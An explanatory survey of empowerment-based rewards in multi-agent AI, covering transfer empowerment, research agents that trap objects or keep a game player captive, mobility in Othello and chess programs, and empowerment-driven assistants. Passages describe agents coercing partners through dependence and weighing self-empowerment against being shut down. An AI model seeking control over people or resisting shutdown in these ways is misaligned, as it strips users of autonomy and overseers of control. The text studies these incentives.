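A does not need locks if P has a strong reason to do as it is told. Suppose A tells P to go left or right, and P obeys with probability q whichever instruction it gets. The channel from A's instruction to P's location then has a capacity of

C = 1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

If P obeys half the time, it might as well be tossing a coin, and A has 0 bits of control over P. A has 0.19 bits if P obeys 75 percent of the time, 0.71 bits at 95 percent, and 1 bit at 100 percent. The reward rises faster the more obedient P already is. Moving P from 50 to 75 percent adds 0.19 bits, while moving it from 95 to 100 percent adds 0.29. An agent therefore has the strongest incentive to eliminate refusals when its partner is already compliant.

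A might raise q by giving better directions. It would gain exactly as much by making refusal more expensive, for instance by firing a fining beam whenever P goes the other way. (It would also earn 0.71 bits from a P that did the opposite of what it was told 95 percent of the time, since A could simply reverse its instructions. The reward is for a reliable response, and obedience is one kind.)

Making a co-player dependent is a less noticeable way to penalize refusal. Suppose P runs on a battery and A controls the only charger. If A charges P only after P has followed an instruction, P has good reason to follow the next one. A helper can also create dependence without a threat, by making itself indispensable, but here A's reward rises because of the threat to withhold charging.

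The loss shows up in P's own empowerment over two steps but not over one. Over one step, P can still go left or right, so its empowerment is 1 bit whether or not it depends on the charger. Over two steps, a P that can choose freely each time can reach four different places, which is 2 bits. If disobeying at the first step leaves P without power to move again, it can reach only three places, and its empowerment falls to about 1.6 bits.

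A listener that is harmed by refusing also loses the protection that Jaques and colleagues saw in its freedom to ignore unhelpful messages. If it loses its power supply when it ignores the speaker, it has a reason to listen to bad advice too.

### Agents that want a predictable world

In experiments, agents rewarded directly for removing uncertainty learned to restrain things. In *Information is Power*, Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) rewarded an agent for keeping its surroundings in a small number of states and for knowing which state they were in. They give the example of an agent that shares a field with a goat and loses track of the goat when it wanders out of sight. An agent with this reward would first look for the goat and then build a fence around it.

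Rhinehart and colleagues rewarded an agent only for reducing its uncertainty, not for any task. In one environment, which had an empty room and a busy one, the agent sought out moving particles and permanently froze them by "tagging" them. In another, it approached a box that was bouncing around a three-dimensional room and stopped it. When the agent was also rewarded for gaining information, it instead trapped the box against a wall, where the box kept bouncing between the wall and the agent. The researchers suspect that this remaining movement was a source of further reward. In a shooting game, agents found and shot monsters although nothing rewarded them for kills.

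Rhinehart and colleagues warn that several robots with such a reward in one place would probably learn to trap or disable each other, and that a robot might do the same to living things unless it expected cooperation to leave it less uncertain. The reward doesn't penalize others for having options, so confinement can result from seeking predictability alone. But particles and boxes are not co-players with goals of their own, and the reward was not transfer empowerment. For comparison, the researchers also trained agents on an estimate of the agents' own empowerment. These agents did not take control of the objects, and in the two environments with particles and boxes, they only kept them in view somewhat more often than a random agent did.

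At the junction, an agent rewarded for predictability can make P's location certain by locking the same three doors forever. Transfer empowerment instead requires P's location to vary because of A's actions.

### Rewarding an agent for a partner that stays the same

A predictable partner can also be useful to everyone, as when two drivers settle on a rule about which side to pass on. In *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021) rewarded an agent for the predictability of a partner that changes its strategy from one encounter to the next. In their example, a volleyball player has a teammate who keeps switching between going for the ball and hanging back. The player can step away from the ball to get the teammate to settle on going for it.

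Their program never observes the partner's strategy directly. A neural network estimates it from the previous encounter, and a second network checks the estimate by using it to predict what happens in the next one. The total reward is

R = (1 − β) · task reward + β · stability reward

In most of the experiments, the stability reward is −1 if the estimated strategy has changed since the last encounter and 0 if it hasn't. *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier method from the same laboratory that also influenced the partner's strategy but had no stability reward. The agent influenced its partner only to the extent that this increased its task reward over repeated encounters. In one example, a self-driving car gains the trust of a speeding driver behind it and then gradually slows that driver down.

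Wang, Shih and colleagues compared the two methods in seven simulated tasks. They also tested an "oracle" that could see the partner's true strategy. In four tasks, the agent chased a hidden partner around a circle. The partner jumped to its next position if the agent finished an encounter inside the circle, but stayed put if the agent finished outside. In a driving task, the other car moved predictably to the right only if the agent had passed on the left and early enough. Only the agent with the stability reward learned to avoid every collision.

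The stability reward also helped in a task where a speaker told the agent its goal in a code. Each time the agent failed to come near the speaker, there was a 50% chance that the speaker would change its code. The agent with the stability reward began making the detour to the speaker after about 250 encounters and later outperformed even the oracle. The agent without it discovered the detour at around 1,250 encounters, but lost task reward while taking it and soon stopped.

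These results depended on several conditions. The partner had to have a strategy it would stick to, and the agent had to be able to bring that strategy about. The stable strategy also had to be as good for the agent as the alternatives, and Wang, Shih and colleagues mainly chose tasks in which all strategies were equally good. One exception was a version of the circle task in which the agent started closer to two unstable positions than to the stable one, and the agent with the stability reward still did best there. In a circle task with three positions, the agent earned most when the weight β was between about 0.4 and 0.8. With a lower weight it did not learn to stabilise its partner, and with a higher weight it neglected the task itself.

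All the partners followed fixed scripts, and the study involved no people. A script has no interests, so the results can't show whether a stabilised partner would be better or worse off. In the driving task, a settled convention would plausibly suit both cars. But the agent would earn just as high a stability reward if it could block two of the other car's three lanes, which the simulation didn't allow.

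### The adversary that kept its victim alive

An experiment in which an agent did have the means to hold a co-player captive comes from video games. Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, wanted computer-controlled enemies that could cope with levels and abilities their designers had not foreseen. They gave the enemy a policy called coupled empowerment minimisation. At each turn, the program scores every available action and takes the one with the highest total:

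score = α_A · (A's own empowerment) + α_P · (P's own empowerment) + α_T · (transfer empowerment from A to P)

A is the enemy and P is the human player's character. The standard weights were 0.5, −0.5 and 0.1, so the enemy gave equal weight to increasing its own options and reducing the player's. The small transfer term kept the enemy within reach of the player when it could not yet do any damage. The program calculated all three quantities over three steps, assuming that the player was equally likely to take any available action. With a positive weight on the player's empowerment, the same formula produces a companion, which members of the group had built two years earlier.

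In the game, the two characters take turns on a grid, and the player wins by reaching a goal tile. Damage does not normally restrict what a character can do until it dies, so empowerment calculated over three steps might not reflect the harm. The researchers therefore made actions fail more often as health fell. A character with one of its four health points left carries out its chosen action only a quarter of the time, which lowers its empowerment at once.

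In one level, both characters stood on a platform surrounded by lava that took one health point per turn from any character in it. With no special abilities, the enemy walked up to the player and blocked its way. When the enemy could also push, it shoved the player into the lava and then moved to block every path back until the player died. The researchers next let it heal the player, which enemies in games do not usually do. It still pushed the player into the lava, but when the player was close to death, it healed the player just enough to keep it alive, and never enough for it to get back to the platform.

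The weights may explain why this happened. A dead player has no options, so letting the player die would reduce the penalty on the player's empowerment. Keeping it alive would increase the enemy's own empowerment, since the enemy's sensors register nearby characters and a living player is something it can still affect. When Guckelsberger and colleagues lowered the weight on the enemy's own empowerment, the enemy let the player die. Captivity was a compromise between these two aims, and the transfer term, at a weight of 0.1, was evidently too weak to keep the player alive on its own.

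Transfer empowerment had a clearer role in a level where the enemy could fire turrets from a distance by stepping on triggers. The enemy's own empowerment did not indicate which trigger to use. Its transfer empowerment was highest on and around the triggers for whichever turret was aimed at the player, and the enemy fired the right turrets as the player moved past. Other changes to the weights also changed the enemy's behavior. A cautious enemy that had shot only at intruders began to chase the player across the level when the weights penalized the player's options more and valued the enemy's own options less.

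Guckelsberger and colleagues describe the study as qualitative and exploratory. They moved the player's character themselves, and planned to use computer players in later work to remove any resulting bias. They chose levels and abilities to bring out a variety of behaviour, and they report individual episodes without counting how often each behaviour occurred.

A more serious limit for the question of control is that the formula explicitly penalized the player's freedom. An enemy that loses points whenever the player has options will probably take them away, so the study does not show that a reward for control alone leads to captivity. Testing that would require an enemy with all its weight on transfer empowerment, in a level with lava or locks, and the researchers did not report such a test. They did note that in their first level, where a wall divides the arena, an enemy that considered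 only transfer empowerment would leave the open middle of its own half and move closer to the player, which is probably how such a test would begin.

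## Reducing an opponent's options in game-playing programs

The dungeon adversary scored each action by adding up its own options and subtracting the player's. Chess and Othello programmers had already used much the same measure for decades, usually the program's mobility (its number of legal moves) minus the opponent's.

Most games are too long for a program to search to the end, so it looks a few moves ahead, assumes both sides will play as well as they can, and scores the positions it reaches with a formula called the evaluation function. In chess, the largest part of that score is usually material, the value of the pieces on the board. Mobility is a smaller term that helps the program choose between moves when material is level.

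### How Othello players run out of safe moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps one or more enemy discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A player with no legal move misses a turn, and whoever has more discs at the end wins.

White starts with discs on d4 and e5, and Black with discs on e4 and d5 (the rows count from the top). Black's four possible first moves are mirror images of each other. If Black plays d3, the disc on d4 turns black and White has only e5 left. From there White can trap black discs in three directions, by playing c3, e3 or c5, so its mobility is three. Each reply produces a different board, which makes White's one-step empowerment log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. White's choice then determines how many moves Black has:

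| White's reply | Name of the opening | Black's legal moves next |
|---|---|---|
| c3 | Diagonal | 4 |
| c5 | Perpendicular | 5 |
| e3 | Parallel | 5 |

A program that looked no further and counted only Black's options would play c3. Rosenbloom (1982), in *A World-Championship-Level Othello Program*, notes that expert players in Japan used the diagonal and perpendicular openings but not the parallel one. Move counts at this depth can't explain that preference, because the perpendicular and parallel openings leave Black with the same number of moves.

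Mobility matters more in the middle of the game, because of the corners. Nobody can trap a disc in a corner, since there is no square beyond it, so it keeps its colour for the rest of the game and protects discs of the same colour next to it along the edge. A player can take a corner only by trapping an enemy disc next to it, so both players avoid the squares next to corners, especially the one diagonally inside. As the board fills up, a player with few moves runs out of harmless ones and has to play one that lets the opponent take a corner. The opponent only needs enough safe moves to wait for this.

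Rosenbloom's program, Iago, beat another program, The Moor, in this way at a tournament in Santa Cruz in 1981. After 30 moves, The Moor led by 32 discs to 2 but had lost its mobility. Iago kept leaving it only a few moves, all bad where possible, and won 51–13. Rosenbloom comments that Black should have been able to make White move wherever Black pleased. Locking three of the four doors gave A the same kind of control at the junction. If Black has four moves and each leaves White a different single reply, Black has 2 bits of influence over White's next move, and White's one-step empowerment is zero.

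### What the mobility term contributed

Iago's evaluation function had four components, each on a scale from −1,000 to 1,000. At move 25, the weights were 468 for stable discs on the edges and corners, 100 for current mobility, 99 for potential mobility and 36 for stable discs in the interior. Potential mobility estimates future moves from the enemy discs that border empty squares. The two mobility terms made up 28 percent of the total weight, but they could still decide many moves in the middle game, when neither side had gained much on the edges. In a game that Iago won 60–3 against a program called Reversi Challenger, its edge score rose sharply only after move 30. After move 32, every move open to its opponent gave up a corner.

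The formula for current mobility compares Iago's count of moves, p, with the opponent's, o (a square that only one player can use counts double):

current mobility = 1000 × (p − o) / (p + o + 2)

Rosenbloom used a ratio because he considered a lead of 4 to 1 more valuable than a lead of 15 to 11. The formula gives these leads 428 and 142 points. It also gives more points for taking moves away from the opponent than for gaining them. If both counts are 4, adding three to Iago's count raises the score from 0 to 230, but subtracting three from the opponent's raises it to 428.

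Iago won all eight of its tournament games in Santa Cruz. An earlier version, which valued discs by the squares they occupied, had finished fifth of eight the year before. But Rosenbloom had also changed the rest of the evaluation and moved the program to a different computer, so the improvement can't be credited to mobility alone.

Kai-Fu Lee, who wrote the Othello program BILL with Sanjoy Mahajan, said in a newsgroup message, *Othello Game in C with Lookahead* (1986), that understanding the edges keeps a program from losing but mobility makes it good. This was an experienced programmer's opinion, not a measurement. Lee and Mahajan's *A pattern classification approach to evaluation function learning* (1988) described how a program could combine its features automatically and use them to estimate the probability of winning. In such a method, mobility counts only as far as it helps predict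 wins.

Buro (1995), in *Statistical Feature Combination for the Evaluation of Game Positions*, reports a result by Moriarty and Miikkulainen that comes closer to a direct comparison. They evolved neural networks by having them play Othello against fixed programs. Once their best network had learned to use mobility, it won 70 percent of its games against a program with no mobility features, even though that program searched three moves ahead and the network only one. Still, the network may have learned other useful things that its opponent lacked.

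Buro's own program, Logistello, at first had 13 features, two of which measured mobility. He compared statistical methods for combining these features but did not test what each feature contributed. The later version that Buro (2000) describes in *Improving Heuristic Mini-Max Search by Supervised Learning* had no separate mobility term. It used tables to look up values for patterns of discs along rows, columns and diagonals, and these patterns captured mobility indirectly. Buro fitted about 1.2 million table values to several million positions labelled with their actual or estimated results. Logistello therefore gave points for restricting the opponent only in patterns where doing so had been associated with better results. In 1997 this version beat the human world champion, Takeshi Murakami, 6–0.

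### Slater's count of chess moves

Eliot Slater's *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility* (1950) gave early statistical evidence linking mobility, the number of legal moves available to a player, to winning in chess. Slater counted both players' legal moves in master games. In 78 games that ended with a winner by move 40, the winners had more moves on average, and this advantage grew as the game went on.

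He then took 380 games in which neither player had won material by move 20. For each level of mobility, he calculated f, which is White's wins minus Black's wins, divided by the number of games. If M is White's lead in mobility, scaled to run from −1 to 1, the results lay close to a straight line:

f = 0.086 + 1.658 M

At M = 0.1, the formula gives about 0.25. The value for a White player who was a pawn ahead at move 20 was only slightly higher, at 0.27.

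Mobility was much less reliable as a guide to single games. Slater counted errors in points, apparently one for mistaking a draw for a win or loss and two for mistaking a win for a loss. Guessing at random gives 89 points per hundred games. Ranking the games by mobility reduced this to 63, and adding material reduced it to 55. These figures may understate how much mobility matters. Buro warns that good players all maintain the features they know to be important, so those features vary little in their games and statistical methods give them too little weight. He therefore trained Logistello on games that included mistakes.

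Slater concluded that a computer might play tolerable strategic chess by maximising its mobility lead over a series of moves, as long as it also dealt with immediate tactics. Alan Turing objected in *Discussion on Dr. E. Slater's Paper on Statistics for the Chess Computer*. He agreed that mobility was a useful measure of who stood better in normal play, but denied that a player should therefore try to maximise it. He compared that reasoning to studying the laundry of men in various positions and concluding that the way to get ahead in life was to send a lot of shirts to the wash.

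Slater replied that a lead in mobility usually appears several moves before any other sign of a strategic advantage. This timing does not prove that mobility causes the advantage, because well-placed pieces could produce both the early lead in mobility and the later attack. The causal link is clearer in Othello, where a player who runs out of safe moves has to open a corner.

Later work supports mobility as a measure more than it supports Slater's hope of relying on it. Dap Hartmann analysed 60,177 positions from grandmaster games and found that different ways of counting mobility, such as legal moves or squares attacked, correlate highly with each other. The Chess Programming Wiki describes the engine OliThink, which evaluates only material and mobility. So a program can maximise mobility and still play proper chess, but OliThink's material count and its search ahead protect it from many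 of the mistakes Turing had in mind.

### When having no moves loses, and when it doesn't

In some games, a player wins by leaving the opponent with no legal moves. In Isolation, players close off squares as they move around the board. In Amazons, each piece moves like a chess queen and then shoots an arrow that blocks a square for the rest of the game.

Even in these games, counting the next moves can mislead. Suppose two pieces are walled off from each other in a simple form of Isolation, where each piece closes the squares it leaves. The first stands beside three free squares, all dead ends, and the second stands at the entrance to a corridor five squares long. The first has three legal moves and the second has one. But the first can move only once more, while the second can move five times and will win.

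In chess, a player with no legal move loses if their king is under attack, and otherwise the game is a draw by stalemate. Suppose Black has only a king on h8, and White has a king on f6 and a queen on g1. White can move the queen to g7, which is checkmate, or to g6, which is stalemate. Both leave Black with no legal moves, so a program that only minimised Black's options would have no reason to choose the win.

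In draughts, players must capture if they can, so having few legal moves can even help a player. Giving away a piece may leave the opponent with only one legal move, capturing it. A program that only minimized the opponent's mobility would therefore give away its pieces one after another. In chess it would give pointless checks, since a check leaves few legal replies. Good made a similar point in the discussion of Slater's paper, citing what he called the alleged motto of a London chess club, never to miss a check because it might be mate.

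In zugzwang, a player has legal moves, but all of them make the position worse, so the player would rather pass. A standard example has a white king on f5 and pawn on e4 against a black king on d4 and pawn on e5. Each king guards its own pawn and attacks the other. Whichever side has to move has five legal moves, all of which abandon its pawn and lose the game. The two sides have equal mobility, and the harm comes from having to move. Similarly, near the end of an Othello game, a player whose only move opens a corner would be better off with no legal move, because the rules would then let the player pass.

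Iago had trouble with bad moves of this kind. At move 42 of its game against a program called Aldaron, it had eleven legal moves, but seven of them immediately gave up a corner. Because Iago counted all eleven as mobility, its evaluation stayed positive until the loss came within range of its search, then fell sharply. Iago won 34–30 only because Aldaron made a mistake at move 59.

### Programs that find mobility on their own

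A general game player receives the rules of an unfamiliar game shortly before it has to play, so its programmers can't build in knowledge specific to that game, such as the value of corners or pawns. Mobility is a convenient measure because the program has to work out the legal moves anyway. James Clune's program, which won the first general game playing competition in 2005, evaluated positions using simplified estimates of each player's payoff, how soon the game would end, and control, which it based on the players' relative mobility. Such a program still has to work out from the rules whether mobility helps, since it may not in a game with forced captures.

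Search can favour restricting an opponent's options even when the evaluation has no mobility term. Levene and Fenner's *The Effect of Mobility on Minimaxing of Game Trees with Random Leaf Values* describes an experiment by Beal and Smith in which a chess program played better the deeper it searched, even though it gave random scores to the positions at the end of its search.

Mobility is a likely explanation. Suppose the scores are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the opponent always picks the reply with the lowest score. If the opponent has m replies, the expected lowest score is 1/(m + 1), which is 0.5 for one reply, 0.2 for four and 0.1 for nine. A program that searches its own move and the reply will therefore tend to choose moves that leave the opponent few options. When it also searches its own next move, it tends to choose positions where it has many options itself.

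Programs have also learned about mobility from the results of games. In *What a Neural Network Can Learn about Othello*, Leouski and Utgoff (1996) trained a network by temporal-difference learning, which adjusts the estimate for each position towards the estimates for later ones. The network learned to recognise patterns related to immediate mobility.

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, given only the rules. Thomas McGrath and colleagues examined how well human chess concepts explained its evaluations at different stages of training. Material explained much of the evaluation early on, while mobility and king safety became important later. AlphaZero received no reward for mobility, so it presumably came to value positions with more mobility because they led to wins more often. But the study measured a statistical association, so AlphaZero may have learned something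 related to mobility that the human concept only approximates.

### Restriction as a means and as a reward

These programs all aim to win, and they use mobility to estimate how likely that is. Better information about the result can therefore replace it. From about move 46, Iago could usually search an Othello game to the end, and it then stopped using its mobility terms. Against Aldaron, Iago's evaluation fell as soon as its search found the consequences of its bad moves. Until then, it had played for a misleading mobility count, much as if mobility were the goal, because search can correct the heuristic only within the depth it reaches.

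Rewarding an agent for restricting its opponent changes which way of playing is best. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for winning and 0.05 points for every turn on which its opponent has only one legal move. It can win now for 1 point, or keep the opponent in that position for 30 turns and then win, for a total of 2.5. Searching further ahead would not make the agent give up the restriction, because the search would show more clearly how much the agent gains by prolonging it. If the 0.05 were part of an evaluation function instead, a program that found the win would take it.

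## Rewarding an agent for its partner's own empowerment: first systems and user tests

The formula behind the dungeon adversary was originally designed for a helper. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, gave the player's own empowerment a positive weight, so their program favoured actions that left the player with more options. (An NPC, or non-player character, is a game character the computer controls.) Researchers had suggested a similar approach for robots in 2014, and another group tested a related reward with people in 2020.

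### A companion in a dungeon

Game designers usually script companions or give them fixed goals, and these companions often behave badly in situations nobody planned for. Guckelsberger and colleagues wanted a companion that could help without being told the player's goal. It had to keep the player alive, support the player without getting in the way, and preserve its own ability to help.

The program looked two steps ahead and scored each action with weights of 0.5 on the player's own empowerment, 0.3 on transfer empowerment from companion to player, and 0.2 on the companion's own empowerment. The researchers found these weights by trial and error and used them in every test.

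The transfer term seems not to belong here, because a helper can raise it by taking control. At the four-door junction, a companion that carries the player everywhere has 2 bits of transfer empowerment and leaves the player with none. Ignoring the companion's own empowerment, it scores 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. A companion that stands by without any influence scores 0.5 × 2 = 1.0, which is higher, but it would score lower than the carrying companion if the two weights were swapped. A companion that holds the keys and leaves every door open scores highest, at 1.6.

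Guckelsberger and colleagues included the transfer term to keep the companion within reach of the player. One of their levels had two rooms joined by a narrow corridor. The companion has few places to go in a corridor, so its own empowerment is low there, and if it had maximized only its own empowerment, it would have stayed in the middle of the first room. When the transfer term had a weight of 0.3 or more, the companion followed the player through the corridor.

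In another level, an enemy was about to shoot the player. As long as the player's empowerment had a positive weight, the companion killed the enemy whatever the other two weights were, even when the enemy posed no threat to the companion. At first this worked only if the player would die within the two steps that the program looked ahead. The researchers therefore made a character's actions fail more often as its health declined, a rule they later reused for the adversary. After that, the companion also protected the player from non-fatal wounds.

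The third test examined whether the companion would get in the player's way. A companion on a square next to the player blocks one of the player's moves, which lowers the player's empowerment. The companion therefore preferred the diagonal squares, where it could stay close without blocking a move. But it also tended to flee from the player's line of fire, because the program gave every player action the same probability, including shooting the companion. Guckelsberger and colleagues corrected this by leaving out player actions that would probably kill the companion. They consider some assumption of trust like this strictly necessary for supportive behaviour, whereas the health rule only makes up for a short lookahead.

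In the last test, enemies threatened both characters at once. If the player could survive a hit, the companion first escaped danger and let the player take the damage, then killed the player's attacker and finally its own. If the player had only one health point left, the companion saved the player and died. Nobody had programmed these priorities, although they depended on the weights.

These levels were hand-built, and the researchers described what happened in them but did not measure how much the companion helped. They left for later work the question of whether people would enjoy playing with it or feel more in control. The abstract of Guckelsberger's doctoral thesis (QMUL Game AI Research Group, 2020) also describes the evidence on companions and adversaries as qualitative and observational.

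A larger test was less encouraging. *A quantitative study of interactions between coupled empowerment maximising and general game playing agents*, a master's thesis at Aalto University that Guckelsberger advised, recorded 39,240 runs on 120 maps with varying rules. The player was a program that chose moves by simulating many possible continuations of the game. It scored fewer points alongside a character with the hostile weights than with one that acted at random, but the supportive behaviour did not emerge.

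This may be because hindering someone is easier than helping them when their goal is unknown. An agent that keeps removing options will eventually remove one the player needs, but adding options helps only if one of them is useful. The thesis used its own game, so its result does not rule out a useful companion in other settings. However, it is the only large count of outcomes for this formula, and it supports the adversary much better than the companion.

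### Three quantities in place of three laws

Salge, Glackin and Polani first suggested the idea for robots at a workshop in 2014, before the dungeon companion, and Salge and Polani detailed it in 2017. They started from Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, which tell a robot to protect humans from harm, to obey them, and to preserve itself, with the earlier laws taking priority. A robot can't apply these laws without understanding words such as "harm", which even lawyers argue about. Salge and Polani proposed three quantities that a robot could calculate instead. The human's own empowerment roughly replaces the first law, transfer empowerment from the human to the robot replaces the second, and the robot's own empowerment replaces the third. They intended these quantities as a guide alongside the robot's main job, not as a complete account of ethical behaviour.

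To show what each quantity contributes, they simulated a robot and a human on a flat floor and calculated each quantity for every position the robot could take. In one simulation, a laser beam blocked the human's path but could not hurt the robot. The human's empowerment was highest when the robot stood in the beam, because the human could then walk past. It was low when the robot stood right beside the human and got in their way.

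Farther away, the robot's position made no difference to the human's empowerment, so a robot that starts there gets no signal to come closer. The beam matters only while the human is near enough to cross it. A robot rewarded only for human empowerment can therefore stay idle at the far end of a building, so Salge and Polani added a transfer term.

Their transfer term measures how much the human's actions affect what the robot senses, which is the opposite direction from the dungeon companion's. In one simulation, the robot switched off automatically whenever the human came too close. The human could therefore stop the robot by stepping towards it, so human-to-robot transfer was higher in a ring around the human at the shutdown distance. The robot's own empowerment began to fall in the same ring, because it risked being unable to act. Whether the robot enters the ring therefore depends on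 how the transfer term is weighted against the term for the robot's own empowerment.

In another simulation, the robot copied the human's movements whenever it could see the human. Transfer was high wherever the robot had a clear view and was not so close that it would shut down. Transfer depends only on how reliably the robot responds, so always moving the opposite way would have worked equally well. Salge and Polani suggest that people could learn such responses and use their movements as simple gestures to direct the robot.

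They give two reasons for preferring this direction. First, a robot can change how it responds to a human but can't redesign how a human responds to it, and people should not have to do the adapting. Second, human-to-robot transfer gives the robot no incentive to take control away from the human. On this point their proposal is a clear improvement on the 2016 companion, which was rewarded for its influence over the player.

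Salge and Polani were less sure how to combine the three quantities. A strict ranking would not work, because the robot could nearly always pursue some tiny gain in human empowerment and would never get to the other two. A weighted sum avoids this but leaves the weights arbitrary. They conjectured that the robot's own empowerment and human-to-robot transfer are short-term substitutes for long-horizon human empowerment. A robot that looked far enough ahead would keep itself in working order because a broken robot can't help anyone later. They did not test this, and the horizons in their simulations were only a few steps long.

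The calculation also fixes each sequence of actions in advance, so it can't properly represent two agents reacting to each other, even though those reactions make the copying robot useful. The split between the terms depends on what each agent can sense. If the human and the robot could both sense everything, the human's own empowerment and human-to-robot transfer would be equal.

The only physical robot that Salge and Polani discuss comes from an earlier project by Leu and colleagues. It followed a person while maintaining its own empowerment, and it avoided narrow passages where it might get stuck. But its designers had explicitly programmed it to follow the person, and its reward did not include the person's empowerment. The 2017 simulations therefore show where each measure would lead a robot to stand, but not whether people would find it helpful there.

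### Assistance without guessing the goal

Du and colleagues gave the first test with human users that they knew of. Most assistive programs try to infer what a person wants from what the person does. This can go wrong if the person acts in ways the program does not expect, or if the true goal is missing from the program's list of candidates. Assistance via Empowerment leaves the goal out and adds the person's empowerment to the agent's ordinary reward:

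R = R_original + c_emp · E_human

R_original covers whatever does not depend on the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions. E_human is the agent's estimate of the person's empowerment in the current state, and the nonnegative coefficient c_emp sets its weight. The agent learns through standard reinforcement learning. It has no access to how the person chooses actions, so it treats the effects of those actions as part of how the environment changes. The reward has no transfer term in either direction and no term for the agent's own empowerment.

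The experiment with human players used the variance of end states over random simulated runs as a proxy for E_human. Du and colleagues checked this proxy on a simulated pendulum, where the true empowerment values are known. Like true empowerment, the proxy was highest when the pendulum was upright and comparatively low when it had too little energy to swing all the way up.

However, variance measures how far apart the outcomes are, not how many there are. Suppose half the random runs end at one end of a ten-metre corridor and half at the other. The variance is 25, and the person has two possible outcomes, or 1 bit. If the runs instead end equally often at eleven points one metre apart, the variance drops to 10, but the person has about 3.5 bits. An agent using the proxy would prefer the first case.

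### Trapped by blocks

The first experiment, on a grid, compared empowerment with goal inference. A simulated person headed straight for a goal but could not move the blocks in the way. The agent could push a block into any free neighbouring space. It could see the person and the blocks but not the goal. In one set-up, two blocks trapped the person in a corner, and in the other, four blocks surrounded the person in the centre.

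The goal-inference agent kept a list of candidate goals and updated their probabilities after each of the person's moves. Du and colleagues gave it either two candidates or every space on the grid, and also tested it with the true goal missing from the list. They ran 100 trials with random goals and counted a trial as a failure if the person had not reached the goal after 1,000 steps. The table gives the success rate and the average number of steps in successful trials.

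| Method | Person in a corner | Person in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal included | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.3 steps |
| Goal inference, every space a candidate | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Empowerment | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.8 steps |
| Variance proxy | 99%, 8.79 steps | 100%, 6.71 steps |
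| Agent that knows the goal | 100%, 4.1 steps | 100%, 1.91 steps |

Goal inference worked better than empowerment when its list of possible goals was short and correct. In the centre, the person then reached the goal in little more than half the steps needed with empowerment. With a long or wrong list, goal inference failed about half the time. The average of 2.27 steps in the third row is low only because it excludes the trials in which the person never reached the goal.

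Nearly all the damage came from cases where an agent that was wrong or unsure about the goal pushed a block onto it. The person walked up to the block and waited, since no other move would bring them closer. Waiting gave the agent no new information, so it did not correct itself, and both stayed where they were until time ran out.

The empowerment agent knew no more about the goal than the others did, but it had a reason to move any block that limited where the person could go. It therefore pushed away the block next to the waiting person and happened to uncover the goal. Du and colleagues suggest combining the methods, using goal inference for speed and empowerment for cases like this one. A better inference program might also solve this case by treating the waiting as a clue, since people rarely stop beside a block for no reason. The comparison therefore supports empowerment more as a safeguard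 against bad guesses than as a general replacement for inference.

The perfect success rate may also depend on the layout. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* retested the method on this type of grid. The method matched a newer rival on the easiest task but did worse than an agent acting at random on the harder ones. The rival's developers ran the retest, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a poor result.

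The grid is also a weak test of the choice between clearing a person's path and carrying the person, the example Du and colleagues use to explain their aim. The agent could only move blocks, so the person always did the walking, whichever reward the agent had.

### Sharing the controls of a lander

In the second experiment, the agent could override a person playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires a main thruster and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Most people find it very hard. Du and colleagues added a copilot that received the player's commands and could replace any it rated clearly worse than the best one available. The copilot was rewarded for landing at the right site but could not see where the site was. It had only the lander's own readings and the player's last 20 commands.

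One version of the copilot also received the empowerment bonus, which the program calculated from ten random runs at each state. Du and colleagues tried coefficients from 0.00001 to 10 and chose 0.001.

They first paired the copilots with simulated pilots that had various faults. One pilot gave a wrong command 30 percent of the time and landed successfully in 11.6 percent of games on its own. The ordinary copilot lowered this to 8.5 percent, while the copilot with the bonus raised it to 30.7 percent. With a pilot that usually repeated its last command, the two copilots did about equally well. With a third pilot, which never touched the controls, the copilot with the bonus landed successfully in 9.7 percent of games and the ordinary one in 5.9 percent. Because the landing rate can improve even when the pilot has no control, a higher rate doesn't by itself show that the pilot has gained control.

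Twenty people aged 21 to 49 then took part in the user study. After 25 practice games, each person played 50 games with each copilot, in an order that varied between participants. Nobody told them how the copilots differed. Both copilots had already trained with a simulated pilot and kept learning as the person played. Participants landed successfully 17 percent of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33 percent with the one with the bonus, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.0001).

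Participants also rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Asking many questions makes it more likely that at least one will show a difference by chance. Du and colleagues therefore also reported p-values with a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each value by the number of questions.

| Statement | With bonus | Without | p | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The copilot made parts of the task easier | 6.4 | 5.55 | 0.001 | 0.007 |
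| The copilot increased my performance | 6.4 | 5.6 | 0.032 | 0.21 |
| I had sufficient control over the lander | 4.7 | 3.6 | 0.025 | 0.175 |
| The copilot often overrode useful controls | 4.5 | 5.35 | 0.053 | 0.371 |
| The copilot provided too much assistance | 3.15 | 3.95 | 0.12 | 0.84 |

Only the first difference remained significant after the correction. The ratings for control and overriding both favoured the bonus, and a real difference of that size could easily go undetected in a study of 20 people. Even with the bonus, participants on average leaned towards agreeing that the copilot often overrode useful commands. When asked which copilot they preferred, they gave the one with the bonus an average of 4.9 out of 7. The most common answer was 7, but answers varied widely.

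Participants' comments help explain the mixed ratings. The copilot with the bonus slowed the lander and kept it steady, but it took away some of the pilot's control over the side thrusters. Most participants could adapt to this and steer the stable craft to the site. The ordinary copilot sometimes swung the lander away from where the pilot was trying to go.

### Whose options the copilot protected

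In the conference abstract, Du and colleagues write that their objective increases a person's autonomy. The lander study can't confirm this, partly because the bonus didn't distinguish between commands from the pilot and commands from the copilot. The program calculated it by simulating random thruster commands and recording how widely the lander's final positions varied. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot and copilot share one lander and that their empowerment is coupled.

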